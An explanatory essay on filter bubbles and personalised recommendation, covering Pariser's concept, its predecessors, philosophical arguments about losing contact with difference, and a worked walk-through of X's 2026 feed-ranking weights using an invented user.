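# Filter bubbles and the loss of "otherness": how personalised recommendation affects exposure to difference

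## What a filter bubble is

A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content or contacts that algorithmic personalisation produces for one person. The American activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and made it the title of a book in 2011. Filter bubbles are attributed to recommender systems, which select and order items or people for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Examples include Facebook's news feed, YouTube's suggested videos, friend suggestions on social networks, and search engines that tailor results to the searcher. Pariser claimed that these systems show people mostly what they already like and agree with, so that unfamiliar ideas and people drop out of view. Some writers call what is lost "otherness", or alterity, meaning whatever differs from oneself and does not reduce to one's own tastes and views. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein fears that its loss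 harms democracy, while the philosopher Byung-Chul Han is concerned about its effect on experience itself.

### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, was hopeful about the idea of a newspaper for one reader. The 1995 book *Being Digital* describes an "interface agent", a program that would read every newswire, follow every broadcast and assemble a personal summary "printed in an edition of one" (quoted in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions). Negroponte called it the Daily Me. The proposal was less one-sided than its later reputation. In another extract from the archive, Negroponte expects the same reader to want a "Daily Us" on a Sunday afternoon, full of things the reader never thought to look for. Readers would also have a knob to turn personalisation up or down and a slider to move political coverage from left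 to right.

Around 1994, before the book came out, first-year students at MIT and the researcher Pascal Chesnais built a working version called FishWrap. According to *The Daily Me* (Harper, 1997), the program asked each of its 700 or so subscribers for a home zip code, academic interests and personal interests, picked stories by keyword, and then adjusted their order to what the subscriber actually read. While Chesnais's sister was in Rwanda in 1994, he read more about the country, and stories about it rose in his edition. When she left he read fewer, and they sank. A survey found that students worried about losing touch with events outside their own interests, so FishWrap gained a common front page to which any subscriber could add a story. On the day of the Oklahoma City bombing, readers ranked the attack below a story about the mugging of Big Bird. FishWrap had therefore linked ranking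 to reading, raised the fear of isolation and tried one remedy for it more than a decade before Pariser wrote.

Pariser was responding to a change at Google. In December 2009, the company extended personalised results to people who had not signed in, using up to 180 days of searches and clicks linked to a browser cookie, according to eWeek's *Google Opens Personalized Results to All*. Anyone who did not want this had to opt out. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP". One got news and links about the spill. The other got investment information and, on the first page, nothing about the spill except a promotional advertisement from BP. The number of results also differed, at about 180 million and 139 million, according to Good's *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding from You*, an edited excerpt from the book.

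The example is weak evidence for what people usually take it to show. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women from the American Northeast, so the difference between their results was not political. Two searches also cannot show that either woman's results had narrowed over time, or that personalisation caused the difference. A second anecdote in the excerpt is closer to the political worry. Pariser noticed that conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, and inferred that Facebook had registered that he clicked more often on progressive friends' links.

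Partisan media existed long before filter bubbles, but Pariser described three differences in a radio interview, The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser* (2011). The filtering is invisible, since users do not know what the software has inferred about them or what it has left out. Users do not choose it, whereas viewers who turn on Fox News or MSNBC know roughly what slant to expect. It is also hard to escape, because so many sites personalise. Filter bubbles therefore lack the user control that Negroponte proposed for the Daily Me.

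The book uses "filter bubble" to cover several different worries. *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?* (Albert, Leysen and colleagues, 2026) identifies four of them: that personalisation feeds people their own ideas as "invisible autopropaganda", that it leaves less room for chance encounters, that it amplifies confirmation bias (the tendency to accept whatever supports what one already thinks), and that it favours sex, gossip and whatever else people click on first. The excerpt in Good adds the loss of the shared facts on which democratic argument relies. One of these worries can be justified without the others. For example, a feed full of celebrity gossip from across the political spectrum would support the worry about gossip but not the one about autopropaganda. Pariser's favourite example of neglected news was the war in Afghanistan, which people of all parties failed to click on.

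### Four terms that people confuse

Three older concepts describe how people can end up among the like-minded without software. Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that matches their views. Homophily is their tendency to connect with others like themselves. An echo chamber is a group whose members mostly hear views they already share, whatever the cause.

An invented user, Marta, illustrates how a filter bubble differs from selective exposure, homophily and an echo chamber. Marta is a nurse who votes for the left. She practises selective exposure when she scrolls past a column defending the government and opens one attacking it. Most of her online friends are nurses of her own age and politics because those are the people she gets on with, which is homophily. Her group chat, where some forty colleagues discuss hospital funding and nobody ever defends the cuts, is an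 echo chamber, though no algorithm orders its messages. The only filter bubble in this example comes from her social media app, which has recorded that she rarely lingers on her conservative brother-in-law's posts and places them so far down her feed that she never reaches them. She did not ask for this and does not know about it.

In practice the four occur together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Suppose that 50% of all political posts on the network lean right, but only 20% of those by Marta's contacts do. A chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, would keep that share at 20%. In her ranked feed the share is 12%, and among the political posts she opens it is 4%. Her choice of friends accounts for the drop from 50% to 20%, the ranking for the drop from 20% to 12%, and her own clicking for the drop from 12% to 4%. A researcher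 who sees only the last figure will find Marta thoroughly isolated but will not know why. Even with all the figures, the effects cannot be fully separated, because the ranking learned from her clicks and the app may have suggested some of her friends.

Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, distinguish mainly between self-selected personalisation, where people decide what to see, and pre-selected personalisation, where a website or advertiser decides, often without the user's knowledge. They reserve "filter bubble" for worries about the pre-selected kind. They also allow for a mixed case, in which someone knowingly chooses pre-selection, for example by using Facebook because its algorithm curates the feed.

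Formal definitions do not always distinguish a user's own choices from algorithmic filtering. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of computational measures, expresses selective exposure as the condition ‖μ − b‖ < ε, where b is the user's belief, μ is the expected ideological position of the content in the user's feed, and ε is a small threshold. Marta's feed could meet that condition because of her clicks or because of the ranking, since the inequality measures only how close the content is to her views. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) argues that like-minded clusters can also form as a by-product of ordinary interaction, without either cause, so the existence of a cluster does not show how it formed.

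Homophily can be beneficial. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, points out that it lets people with a rare interest find one another across great distances and lets members of vulnerable minorities support one another. Bruns argues that for a group's information to diverge seriously from everyone else's, its members would have to seek out agreement and also avoid people who disagree, a behaviour researchers call selective avoidance.

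### What studies measure under the name

Bruns also objects to the concept itself. Pariser wrote for a general audience and never clearly defined "filter bubble", so the term remains "vague and founded in anecdotes", and Sunstein did not clearly define "echo chamber" either. Researchers who wanted to test either idea had to supply their own definitions, so a study that finds filter bubbles may not contradict one that finds none. Bruns, for example, defines an echo chamber as a group whose members prefer to connect with one another, by following or friending, and a filter bubble as a group whose members prefer to communicate with one another, by commenting or replying. Neither definition mentions an algorithm, so counting who replies to whom on Twitter would test for a filter bubble in Bruns's sense but not in the sense of Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues.

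The objection is a good one, but it is a reason to say what one has measured rather than to drop the subject. Albert and colleagues did this. They searched four databases for papers from 2011 to 2024 that combined "filter bubble" with terms for personalisation. The search returned 961 records. Removing duplicates left 626, screening titles and abstracts left 313, and examining the full papers left 116. They coded 40 of the 116 using grounded theory, in which researchers draw their categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. They coded in four rounds of ten papers: first a random draw, then papers on mitigating filter bubbles, papers from outside computer science, and finally papers that modelled the user's context. They stopped when new papers yielded no new concepts. One of the researchers then applied the finished scheme to seven papers published after 2024, and it needed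 no changes.

This produced three types of bubble. Researchers studying the algorithmic exposure bubble look at what the system recommends, before the user responds. Michiels and colleagues measured the topical and political variety of recommendations on two news websites. Researchers studying the user-behaviour-narrowing bubble look at what people click, watch or buy. Anwar and colleagues modelled a loop in which each round of consumption trains the next round of recommendations, and tracked the variety of what users consumed. Researchers studying the preference-reinforcement bubble look at what users want or believe, and whether repeated contact with the system hardens those preferences or beliefs. Gausen and colleagues compared four algorithms with different objectives and followed users' preferences under each. They also measured exposure, so one study can cover more than one type of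 bubble.

Marta could be in any one of these bubbles without the others. Her feed might narrow while she keeps reading the same few things as before. She might click on less and less of a feed that stays just as broad. Or, after having a baby, she might read only about newborns for a month without any change in her politics.

Even within one type, "narrower" has more than one meaning. Anwar and colleagues measured both the variety within each user's consumption and the differences between users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier work in which conventional algorithms made users more alike without much reducing the variety each consumed. This is a loss of diversity, but nearly the opposite of what Pariser described, in which each user ends up in a separate universe.

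The three types also give an incomplete picture of the evidence. Albert and colleagues chose papers for their variety, so the 40 do not show how common each type is. They also left out papers that mainly examined the consequences of a presumed bubble, so their scheme excludes much of the research on tolerance and prejudice. They found that most studies vary the algorithm, and that studies much less often vary the interface, the available items or the interventions of editors and owners. Definitions also affect results. A review of 129 echo chamber studies traced conflicting findings partly to differences in definition and measurement.

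### The chain of claims

Taken whole, the filter bubble claim joins four claims together:

- Ranking favours the familiar. Software that orders items by predicted response puts what resembles a user's past choices ahead of what does not.
- Exposure narrows. The user sees a smaller range of topics, sources or viewpoints than another way of ordering the items would have given.
- Contacts narrow. The user meets, follows and talks to fewer people who are different.
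- Attitudes and judgement change. The user becomes less tolerant, more biased and more separate from others.

Claims about how a system ranks items and claims about how narrow a person's view of the world becomes need separate evidence. For the claim about ranking, Pariser offered a reason in an interview, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011): a film recommender will recommend a film that the viewer will rate a four over one with an even chance of a five or a one. The second film's expected rating is only three. But cautious ranking does not necessarily leave a person with a narrow view of the world, because people have other sources. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues cite research in which heavy users of partisan outlets also used more mainstream news than average. A study of one feed does not cover the rest of a person's reading, viewing and conversation.

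A site can also narrow a person's contacts without narrowing the content they see, or the reverse. It might show Marta articles from every side but suggest only left-wing nurses as friends. Pariser came to think he had put too much weight on content. In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he said that people's beliefs may depend more on their relationships, with content as a layer on top, and that platforms matter partly because they shape which communities people end up in.

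The filter bubble argument has been most mistaken about how exposure affects attitudes. Pariser's book assumed that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. By 2021 he called that assumption "a bit of a naive or a simplistic view". He told The Markup that the liberal often sees the most inflammatory item from Fox and thinks worse of everyone who watches it. If so, showing that a feed hides opposing views does not show that hiding them does harm, and adding more of those views may do no good. Attitudes also shape feeds, because people with strong views click on partisan posts and so get partisan feeds. One-sided feeds and hostile attitudes would therefore be correlated even if the feeds changed nobody's mind.

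Researchers have sometimes had to infer the effects of algorithmic selection from studies of people who choose one-sided news for themselves, because they lacked better evidence. When Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues reviewed the field in 2016, they found experiments and surveys on the effects of choosing such news, but no comprehensive study of the effects of having an algorithm choose it. Findings about the first group do not automatically apply to the second, since people who seek out partisan news may differ from people who merely receive it. Researchers have since run experiments that change the recommendations themselves.

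Even if one step fails, later ones may also still hold. Suppose a study finds that ranking leaves the share of right-leaning posts in Marta's feed at 20 in 100, the same as in a chronological feed. Her exposure has not narrowed by that measure. The ranking could still worsen her view of conservatives if the 20 it shows her are the angriest right-leaning posts her contacts made that day.

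## Why losing contact with difference might matter

Even if Marta's app hides her brother-in-law's posts, it is not obvious that she has lost anything worth having. People who think she has lost something disagree about what it is. In arguments drawn from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, the harm is to her relationship with her brother-in-law as a person. For Han, it is to her ability to have experiences that change her, and for Sunstein, it is to the conversation that citizens need to govern themselves. All of these arguments combine claims about what people need with claims about what platforms do, and the evidence for the claims about platforms is often thin.

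### A person and a profile

The Lithuanian-born French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas (1905–1995) asked where ethics comes from before anyone has a theory of duty, virtue or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emmanuel Levinas* (2006), he thought it came from encountering another person, who speaks, pleads or commands, and for whom we feel responsible before we have thought about it.

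The argument starts from the claim that another person is always more than our idea of them. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), Levinas uses the word "face" for the way another person presents himself, "exceeding the idea of the other in me". He does not mean physical features, since anyone listing those is treating the person as an object. *Levinas's Ethics in the Age of Social Media* (Kølle, 2026) quotes his later remark that the best way to meet someone is not even to notice the colour of their eyes.

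Levinas draws an ethical conclusion from this. Marta cannot work out beforehand everything she owes her brother-in-law, because she discovers it when he addresses her. If a description took his place, nobody would address her. Kølle connects this point to the history Levinas lived through. Identity papers, racial profiles and stock images of "the Jew" or "the Slav" reduce people to a few traits, and dehumanisation commonly begins with that reduction.

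A recommender system's profile is a crude description of its user. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) presents the user as a function that takes in data about past behaviour, x, and returns a recommendation, y. Two people with the same x would get the same y, however much they differed in ways that x leaves out. Machidon fears that this reinforces old habits and leaves less room for personal growth. Machidon also warns that people who let software choose what deserves their attention may get worse at choosing, much as automation eroded manual crafts, and calls this "moral deskilling", a term borrowed from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In Machidon's view, adding variety or chance to recommendations would help but would not be enough, because these systems inherently reduce people to measurable traits and platforms profit from engagement. Machidon therefore also wants regulation, and lessons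 about algorithms in schools.

Unlike Machidon, who worries about the user, Kølle is concerned with the people the user sees on the screen. Levinas always imagined two people in the same place at the same time. On Facebook, the other person appears as photos, posts and likes. Anyone can view these at any hour, and the company turns them into data for advertisers. Kølle argues that this favours likeness over otherness, because the platform has no use for what it cannot measure.

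Every description leaves something out, though, and people accept this. A nurse's notes do not insult a patient as long as the nurse also talks to him. A profile conflicts with Levinas's idea only when it replaces contact with the person. If Marta's app puts her brother-in-law's posts at the top of her feed, it relies on a crude picture of them both, but he can still surprise her. If it buries his posts, she will not see anything that could correct the prediction that he does not interest her.

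Levinas also offers little support for more balanced feeds. *The philosopher's fear of alterity*, an article in *Radical Philosophy*, points out that he did not mean "difference" in the ordinary sense. Ordinary differences between people can be known, so for Levinas they belong to what he calls "the Same". A feed split evenly between left and right would therefore contain no more otherness, in his sense, than a one-sided feed. The article also denies that the "face" is a universal idea. It traces the idea to Judaeo-Christian culture and argues that Levinas used it to raise that culture above people from outside the West.

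A crude profile may help as well as harm the person it describes. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) agrees that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires, or desires about what to desire. Marta might wish she cared more for long articles than for celebrity gossip, but the app registers only that she lingers on the gossip. Yet Brown argues that recommendations also lead people to question who they are. Seeing a screen full of gossip may make Marta ask whether she wants to be someone who reads it.

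### Han on experience without resistance

In *The Expulsion of the Other* (2018), Byung-Chul Han, a Korean-born philosopher who teaches in Berlin, asks what happens to people who never meet anything that resists them. The book appeared in German in 2016 and in a Spanish edition, *La expulsión de lo distinto*, in 2022.

In its opening chapter, Han argues that an experience in the full sense changes the person who has it, and that only something different from that person can do this. People who travel everywhere and come home unchanged have had no experience in this sense. Han calls the other's power to oppose, disturb or hurt its "negativity", and even says that the essence of experience is pain.

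Another reason a self needs difference, Han holds, is that it gets its shape from contrast with what it is not. Without that contrast, more and more of the same builds up without form. Han explains why nobody notices by comparing this buildup to fat. The body makes antibodies against an infection, which comes from outside, but not against fat.

Han argues that digital networks help people find others who are like them and think like them, and lead them away from strangers, so their range of experience keeps shrinking. Streaming services feed viewers series that match their taste, and the "like" button gives people more of what they already enjoy. In his view, people collect friends and followers without ever encountering anyone different. Han concludes that the destructive pressure on people now comes from within, and that depression has replaced repression as the sign of a sick society.

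If only what hurts or changes a person counts as experience, a comfortable feed provides none by definition, so Han's argument depends on whether feeds really are comfortable. Han gives little reason to believe they are. The chapter's only source on how networks behave is Pariser, whose own evidence was largely anecdotal, and it gives no figures for its claim about depression. In *Between Critique and Determinism*, Sánchez Lorda makes the same complaint about Han's later book *Infocracy* (2022), which argues that the disappearance of the other ends public discussion. Sánchez Lorda finds theoretical arguments in the book but no empirical evidence, and no statement of which model of democracy Han has in mind. Han also treats users as passive, and Sánchez Lorda counters this with the sociologist Manuel Castells's work on the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish Indignados, movements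 whose members used the internet to mobilise against governments and the established order.

In *Contingent Encounters*, Potter (2023) attacks the filter bubble thesis as technological determinism, the belief that a technology's design determines how people behave. Potter draws on the French philosopher Louis Althusser's "philosophy of the encounter". Althusser adopted an ancient idea that atoms fall side by side through empty space until one swerves and hits another, and that everything that exists comes from such collisions. The world, and any social arrangement in it, could therefore have turned out differently. Potter applies this to online groups. Someone in a close-knit cluster of football fans may belong to no political cluster. Clusters overlap and information passes between them, and how polarised their members become depends on how they use the network. Potter argues that blaming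 the software draws attention away from economic inequality and divisive politics.

Potter's claim that people meet more varied sources online than offline rests on research from before 2023, including a 2016 study. Potter also holds the platforms partly responsible. Clusters of similar people spread divisive content faster, this content keeps people on the site, and the site sells their attention to advertisers. People therefore meet opposing views by design. Like Han, Potter is making a claim about what technology does, so their positions are closer than they look. Han thinks difference disappears from the screen, while Potter thinks it appears there as provocation. If Potter is right, Han's account of experience is incomplete, because a post that makes Marta furious disturbs her but need not teach her anything.

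### Polarisation, isolation and banalisation

Nathalie Smuha, a researcher at KU Leuven's law faculty, combines the ideas of Levinas with those of the political theorist Hannah Arendt. Arendt argued that people need a "public realm", a common space where they can look at the same thing from different positions and so check their picture of reality. Other people are always there, but this space has to be built and can be destroyed. Arendt expected loneliness and conformity where it gives way to a mass society that behaves like one big household with one opinion. *The Human Condition in an Algorithmized World* (Smuha, 2022) describes three ways the use of AI systems can damage people's relations with others.

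Polarisation is the concern most closely related to the filter bubble. Platforms rank posts by engagement, extreme posts attract more engagement than nuanced ones, and users see more of what they already like. Smuha adds that a politician can give different groups entirely different messages without having to answer for them in public, a consequence that Pariser's critics seldom discuss. In a footnote, Smuha acknowledges studies which found that users also see material from the other side.

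Smuha uses "isolation" mostly to mean the effects of surveillance. Detailed profiles allow companies and governments to manipulate people or silence dissenters, and facial recognition cameras can deter people from gathering. Smuha quotes Arendt on Montesquieu, who saw that tyranny depends on keeping subjects apart through fear and suspicion.

Banalisation happens to the people who run the systems. Arendt concluded that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the camps, was more thoughtless than monstrous, because he never considered how others might judge his actions. Smuha pairs this with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which participants believed that they were giving a volunteer electric shocks. Participants obeyed more often when the volunteer was further away. Smuha argues that AI systems put a similar distance between the people who use them and the people they affect.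 They also split responsibility among many people and make decisions look objective. The people using these systems see a computer screen instead of the other person's face, which Levinas thought appeals to our conscience.

Only the argument about polarisation depends on what people see in their feeds. Surveillance could isolate people even if their feeds were varied. Banalisation fits automated decisions about people, such as matches from a face recognition camera, better than it fits a ranking. The idea could be stretched to cover an engineer who adjusts a feed and never meets the brother-in-law whose posts drop in the ranking, but Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone, while the engineer may not know of any harm. Smuha insists that people design these systems and could use them differently, and that the technology speeds up and enlarges harmful practices. This largely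 answers Potter's charge of determinism, but it also weakens the claim to one about what AI could do to relations between people.

### Sunstein's two conditions for democracy

In *#Republic*, Sunstein (2017) makes a political argument that does not depend on Levinas's view of persons or Han's view of experience. Sunstein holds that free expression in a democracy requires more than the absence of censorship. People should also come across material they would not have chosen in advance, including views that irritate them. Most citizens should have a wide range of experiences in common, such as a national holiday, the Olympics or a *Star Wars* film. Sunstein expects that like-minded people who talk only to one another will become more extreme, and that people with little in common will struggle to understand one another and solve shared problems. Sunstein proposes an "architecture of serendipity",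 in which people often meet topics they did not select, without a government forcing them to look.

Some evidence suggests that talking with like-minded people leads to extremism. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* describes an experiment in which liberals and conservatives deliberated on three issues. Beforehand, some liberals wanted to know what a climate agreement would cost the poor, and some conservatives were open to same-sex civil unions. Afterwards, opinions were much less varied on all three issues. Sunstein also compared the votes of federal appeals court judges. The gap between Democratic and Republican appointees was 10 percent on mixed panels and 30 percent on panels where everyone came from the same side. But jurors, judges and discussion groups argue with one another, so they resemble Marta's group chat more than her feed, which she mostly reads alone.

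A book review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond objects that Sunstein never makes a convincing case that most people online seek out only echo chambers. Sunstein largely concedes this in the book, writing that most people spend their time on mainstream sites, that many are curious about opposing views, and that "my central claims are not empirical". The objection therefore bears on how urgent the problem is but does not undermine the ideal.

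Other critics doubt that there was ever a better time. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replies to Sunstein that people get most of their common experience from everyday life: school, holidays, fast food, illness, having a body. Schudson adds that a century ago people could more easily avoid anyone of the other party, the other sex or another branch of Christianity. Weinberger (2017), in *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, recalls growing up with the newspaper closest to his parents' politics and skipping stories outside his usual interests. Neither offers data, and Weinberger doubts that anyone can settle the comparison. Sunstein does not rely on it, and has written that the past "was hardly idyllic". If earlier media and neighbourhoods were just as narrow, personalisation has not replaced something better, but people may still meet too little that is unfamiliar.

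In *Whose Republic?*, a review of the first edition of Sunstein's book, the legal scholar Anupam Chander (2002) argues that the shared experiences in traditional mass media were mostly those of the majority. Minorities got a "Daily Them", in which people like themselves seldom appeared, and usually in distorted form. Sunstein had suggested that Israel's old policy of a single television channel helped democracy because everyone talked about the same issues. Chander wonders whether Muslim and Christian Israelis would agree. He argues that online spaces give minorities fuller citizenship, and that the pressing problem is that many people have no internet access. Chander was also reassured that filters of the time matched keywords and could not detect a text's politics. By 2017, however, as Sunstein describes, Facebook was using the pages people liked to sort them into five groups, from very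 conservative to very liberal.

Weinberger reports that Sunstein sees value in "enclave deliberation", in which like-minded people talk mostly among themselves. It lets people whom high-status speakers would drown out develop ideas that they can later bring to the wider public. Weinberger thinks this understates the value of such groups, because nearly all progress happens inside them. Evolutionary biologists advanced their field by arguing with one another, not with creationists. Weinberger argues that the problem with some closed groups is that their beliefs or methods are mistaken, and agreement alone does not show that. Chander disagrees with Sunstein more fundamentally, because Sunstein values an enclave for what it adds to the general debate, while Chander also values what it gives its members. An unplanned encounter may be far harder on a member of a harassed minority than on Marta,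 and Sunstein's two conditions do not account for that.

### What evidence can settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can measure whether networks steer people away from those unlike them, as Han asserts, or show them more variety than they meet offline, as Potter does. They can also measure whether ranking favours extreme posts, whether personalised feeds leave people with fewer experiences in common, and whether an online community helps a minority take part in politics. Han's link between sameness and depression can be tested too, as can Machidon's worry about judgement if good judgement is first defined.

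No measurement could show that Marta owes her brother-in-law a hearing, that an experience has to hurt, or that a good citizen puts up with irritating views. Levinas's claim is the hardest to test, because he holds that a person's otherness goes beyond any description of them, and a measure of it would be another description.

Sunstein's call for shared experiences rests partly on a value and partly on a prediction that a diverse society with fewer shared experiences will handle its common problems worse. The ideal would lose much of its point if this prediction were false. Even if it is true, people still have to decide how much unwanted material they should accept in order to handle those problems better, and whose experiences should be the common ones.

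Whether personalised recommendation causes a "loss" depends on what it is compared with. Marta's ranked feed shows her a smaller share of right-leaning posts than a chronological feed would, so by that comparison she has lost some exposure to difference. But she may see a much wider range of views than her grandparents found in the one newspaper they took. Researchers can measure her exposure against either baseline, but the measurements can't establish which one she was entitled to.

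## How a feed predicts what a person will like

The first claim in the filter bubble argument is that ranking favours the familiar. Checking it requires knowing which responses the software predicts and how much each one counts, and platforms seldom publish either. X, formerly Twitter, published part of its ranking code in 2023 and the code of a rebuilt system in 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch, reports that the August 2026 release included the parameters that weight different signals in "For You", the feed people see when they open the app.

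*What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the code as of 13 August, lists what X held back from the release, including the trained numbers inside the live prediction model and the method for building each user's history of actions. Outsiders can read how X combines its predictions about a user, but without the missing parts they cannot reproduce those predictions. They also cannot confirm that X's servers run the published code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubted that an earlier release would clarify much, partly because that release left the role of Grok, the company's AI model, unclear.

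### Gathering the candidates

X cannot score every post on the site for every user, so it first collects a few thousand candidates. In the notes to its code, X (2026) describes two main sources. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. A model called Phoenix searches everyone else's posts for ones the user might respond to. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts that contain muted words, posts by blocked authors and anything the user has already seen. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August code, 50 posts remain after scoring and 35 reach the feed. The other 15 are spares, because a final safety check removes some posts.

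Marta's past behaviour affects which posts are scored at all. The first source contains posts from the nurses she follows, and the second uses her earlier likes and replies to search for others. A post that neither source picks up cannot appear in her feed, even if she would have enjoyed it very much.

### People and posts as lists of numbers

The software needs a way to compare a person with a post before it can search strangers' posts for Marta. Content-based filtering uses the subject of each post. If Marta has liked several posts on hospital staffing, it finds her more on that subject. It can recommend a post that somebody wrote a minute ago, but it tends to stay with subjects she already reads about.

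Collaborative filtering uses the behaviour of similar users instead. If people who liked the same staffing posts as Marta also liked a video about sourdough, the feed shows her that video, even if she has never shown interest in bread. This can lead her to new subjects, but the recommendations still depend on the tastes of people who resemble her. The method also has little data on a post so new that nobody has reacted to it.

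Modern systems usually do this with vectors, or lists of numbers. Each user has a vector u, each post has a vector p of the same length, and the predicted match is their dot product:

match(u, p) = u · p = u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + … + uₙpₙ

Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until the product is high when the user engaged with the post and low when the user did not. Posts that attract the same people end up with similar vectors, and so do people who engage with the same posts.

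Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and Marta's is (0.9, 0.4). A post about ward staffing at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76. The sourdough video at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.45, and a column praising spending cuts at (−0.6, 0.2) scores −0.46. If the search keeps the two highest-scoring items, it drops the column. Real vectors are much longer, and nobody decides in advance what each number stands for. A small trained model that X released for outsiders to run uses vectors of 256 numbers.

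X uses one neural network to turn a user's features and engagement history into a vector, and another to turn each post into a vector. It then retrieves the posts whose vectors have the highest dot products with the user's. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the user's vector as partly stable and partly based on recent activity. If Marta changed what she engaged with, different posts from strangers should reach her, but her older habits would still affect the results.

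X judges relevance mainly from users' behaviour. According to its notes, the system learns relevance from sequences of engagement, without hand-made descriptions of what posts contain. A separate service classifies posts by category and checks for spam and rule-breaking.

Engagement includes replies as well as likes. If Marta regularly argued under columns about spending cuts, training would treat those columns as a good match for her and move their vectors closer to hers. A column can therefore be similar to what she has engaged with before without being similar to her opinions.

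### From many predictions to one score

The candidates from both sources then go to a second model, which predicts what the user would do with each post. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. X's notes from May 2026 list 15 predicted actions. They include liking, replying, reposting, sharing and following the author, and also tapping "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions in the August code. X multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

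score(u, p) = Σ wₐ × P(a | u, p)

Here a is an action, wₐ is its weight, and P(a | u, p) is the predicted probability that user u will take that action on post p. The probabilities are specific to each user, while the company sets the weights according to what it wants more or less of. In August a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the post's link 20 and a report −234.

The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. People who concluded from those last figures that one report cancels 468 likes were therefore mistaken. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have much effect. A 0.1% chance that Marta will report a post lowers its score by 0.234 points, about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

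The table applies three of the August weights to invented probabilities for Marta, who in this example has taken to arguing with strangers about nurses' pay. The third weight, −43.2 for "not interested", comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by Mick, who reads each release with the help of the chatbot Claude. Marta follows the nurse and her brother-in-law, but we assume for now that neither follows her back.

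| Post | Like | Reply | Not interested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse describes a well-run ward | 40% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.200 + 0.100 − 0.043 = 0.257 |
| A commentator writes that nurses are overpaid | 2% | 12% | 0.4% | 0.010 + 0.600 − 0.173 = 0.437 |
| Her brother-in-law calmly defends the cuts | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.025 + 0.050 − 0.043 = 0.032 |

Marta is twenty times as likely to like the nurse's post as the commentator's, but X ranks the commentator's post first. If X ranked by likes alone, the nurse's post would come first and the commentator's last. X gives a reply the same weight whether Marta would write to thank someone or to insult them. Both conservative posts disagree with her, but X ranks the one that provokes her above the calm one. The section "How feeds present opponents" covers experiments on whether feeds bring people more of what they dislike.

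The feed uses Marta's earlier arguments to predict that she will reply, so it is still personalising based on her past. But this is not the narrowing Pariser described, because she never agreed with the commentator.

Negative predictions can undo the effect. The commentator is a stranger, and X multiplies strangers' scores by 0.75, so the post scores 0.328. If the predicted chance that Marta would tap "not interested" rose from 0.4% to 0.7%, the score would fall to 0.231 and the nurse's post would rank above it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula because people could improve their feeds by indicating what they did not want. Marta could also use the button to narrow her feed deliberately, by tapping it on every conservative post she saw.

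### How the weights change

Social Media Today listed X's 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. The models that predict the probability of each action also changed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how much X favours conversation.

By early December 2026 the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, according to Mick, whose thread is the only source for these figures. The penalty for "not interested" has fallen since August from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times, although Mick presents the change as a heavier penalty.

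Small changes like these can reorder a feed. If the reply weight is still 5 and strangers' posts still lose a quarter of their score, the nurse's post now gets 0.327 and the commentator's 0.293, so the nurse's post comes first even though nothing about Marta or the posts has changed. A study of X's feed in one month may therefore not describe the feed a few months later.

Mick reports that X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. By X's own description, a labelled post earns nothing for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was active because one of its switches is missing from the public code. A commentator who wrote "Nurses are overpaid. Prove me wrong" might lose the 0.6 points that put the post first, but a post that provoked Marta without asking for an answer might still earn points for predicted replies.

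Reading time could also act as a counterweight. In August, each second that the model expected a user to spend on a post added 0.004 to the post's score, so it took 125 seconds to match a like predicted with certainty. In October 2026, Elon Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Giving reading more weight could help a long article that Marta finishes without interacting with it, but it could equally help one that she reads to the end because it appals her.

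### Strangers and friends

After adding up the predictions, X adjusts the scores using fixed rules, several of which favour accounts the user already follows. People at the company still choose these rules and the numbers in them, although X wrote that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

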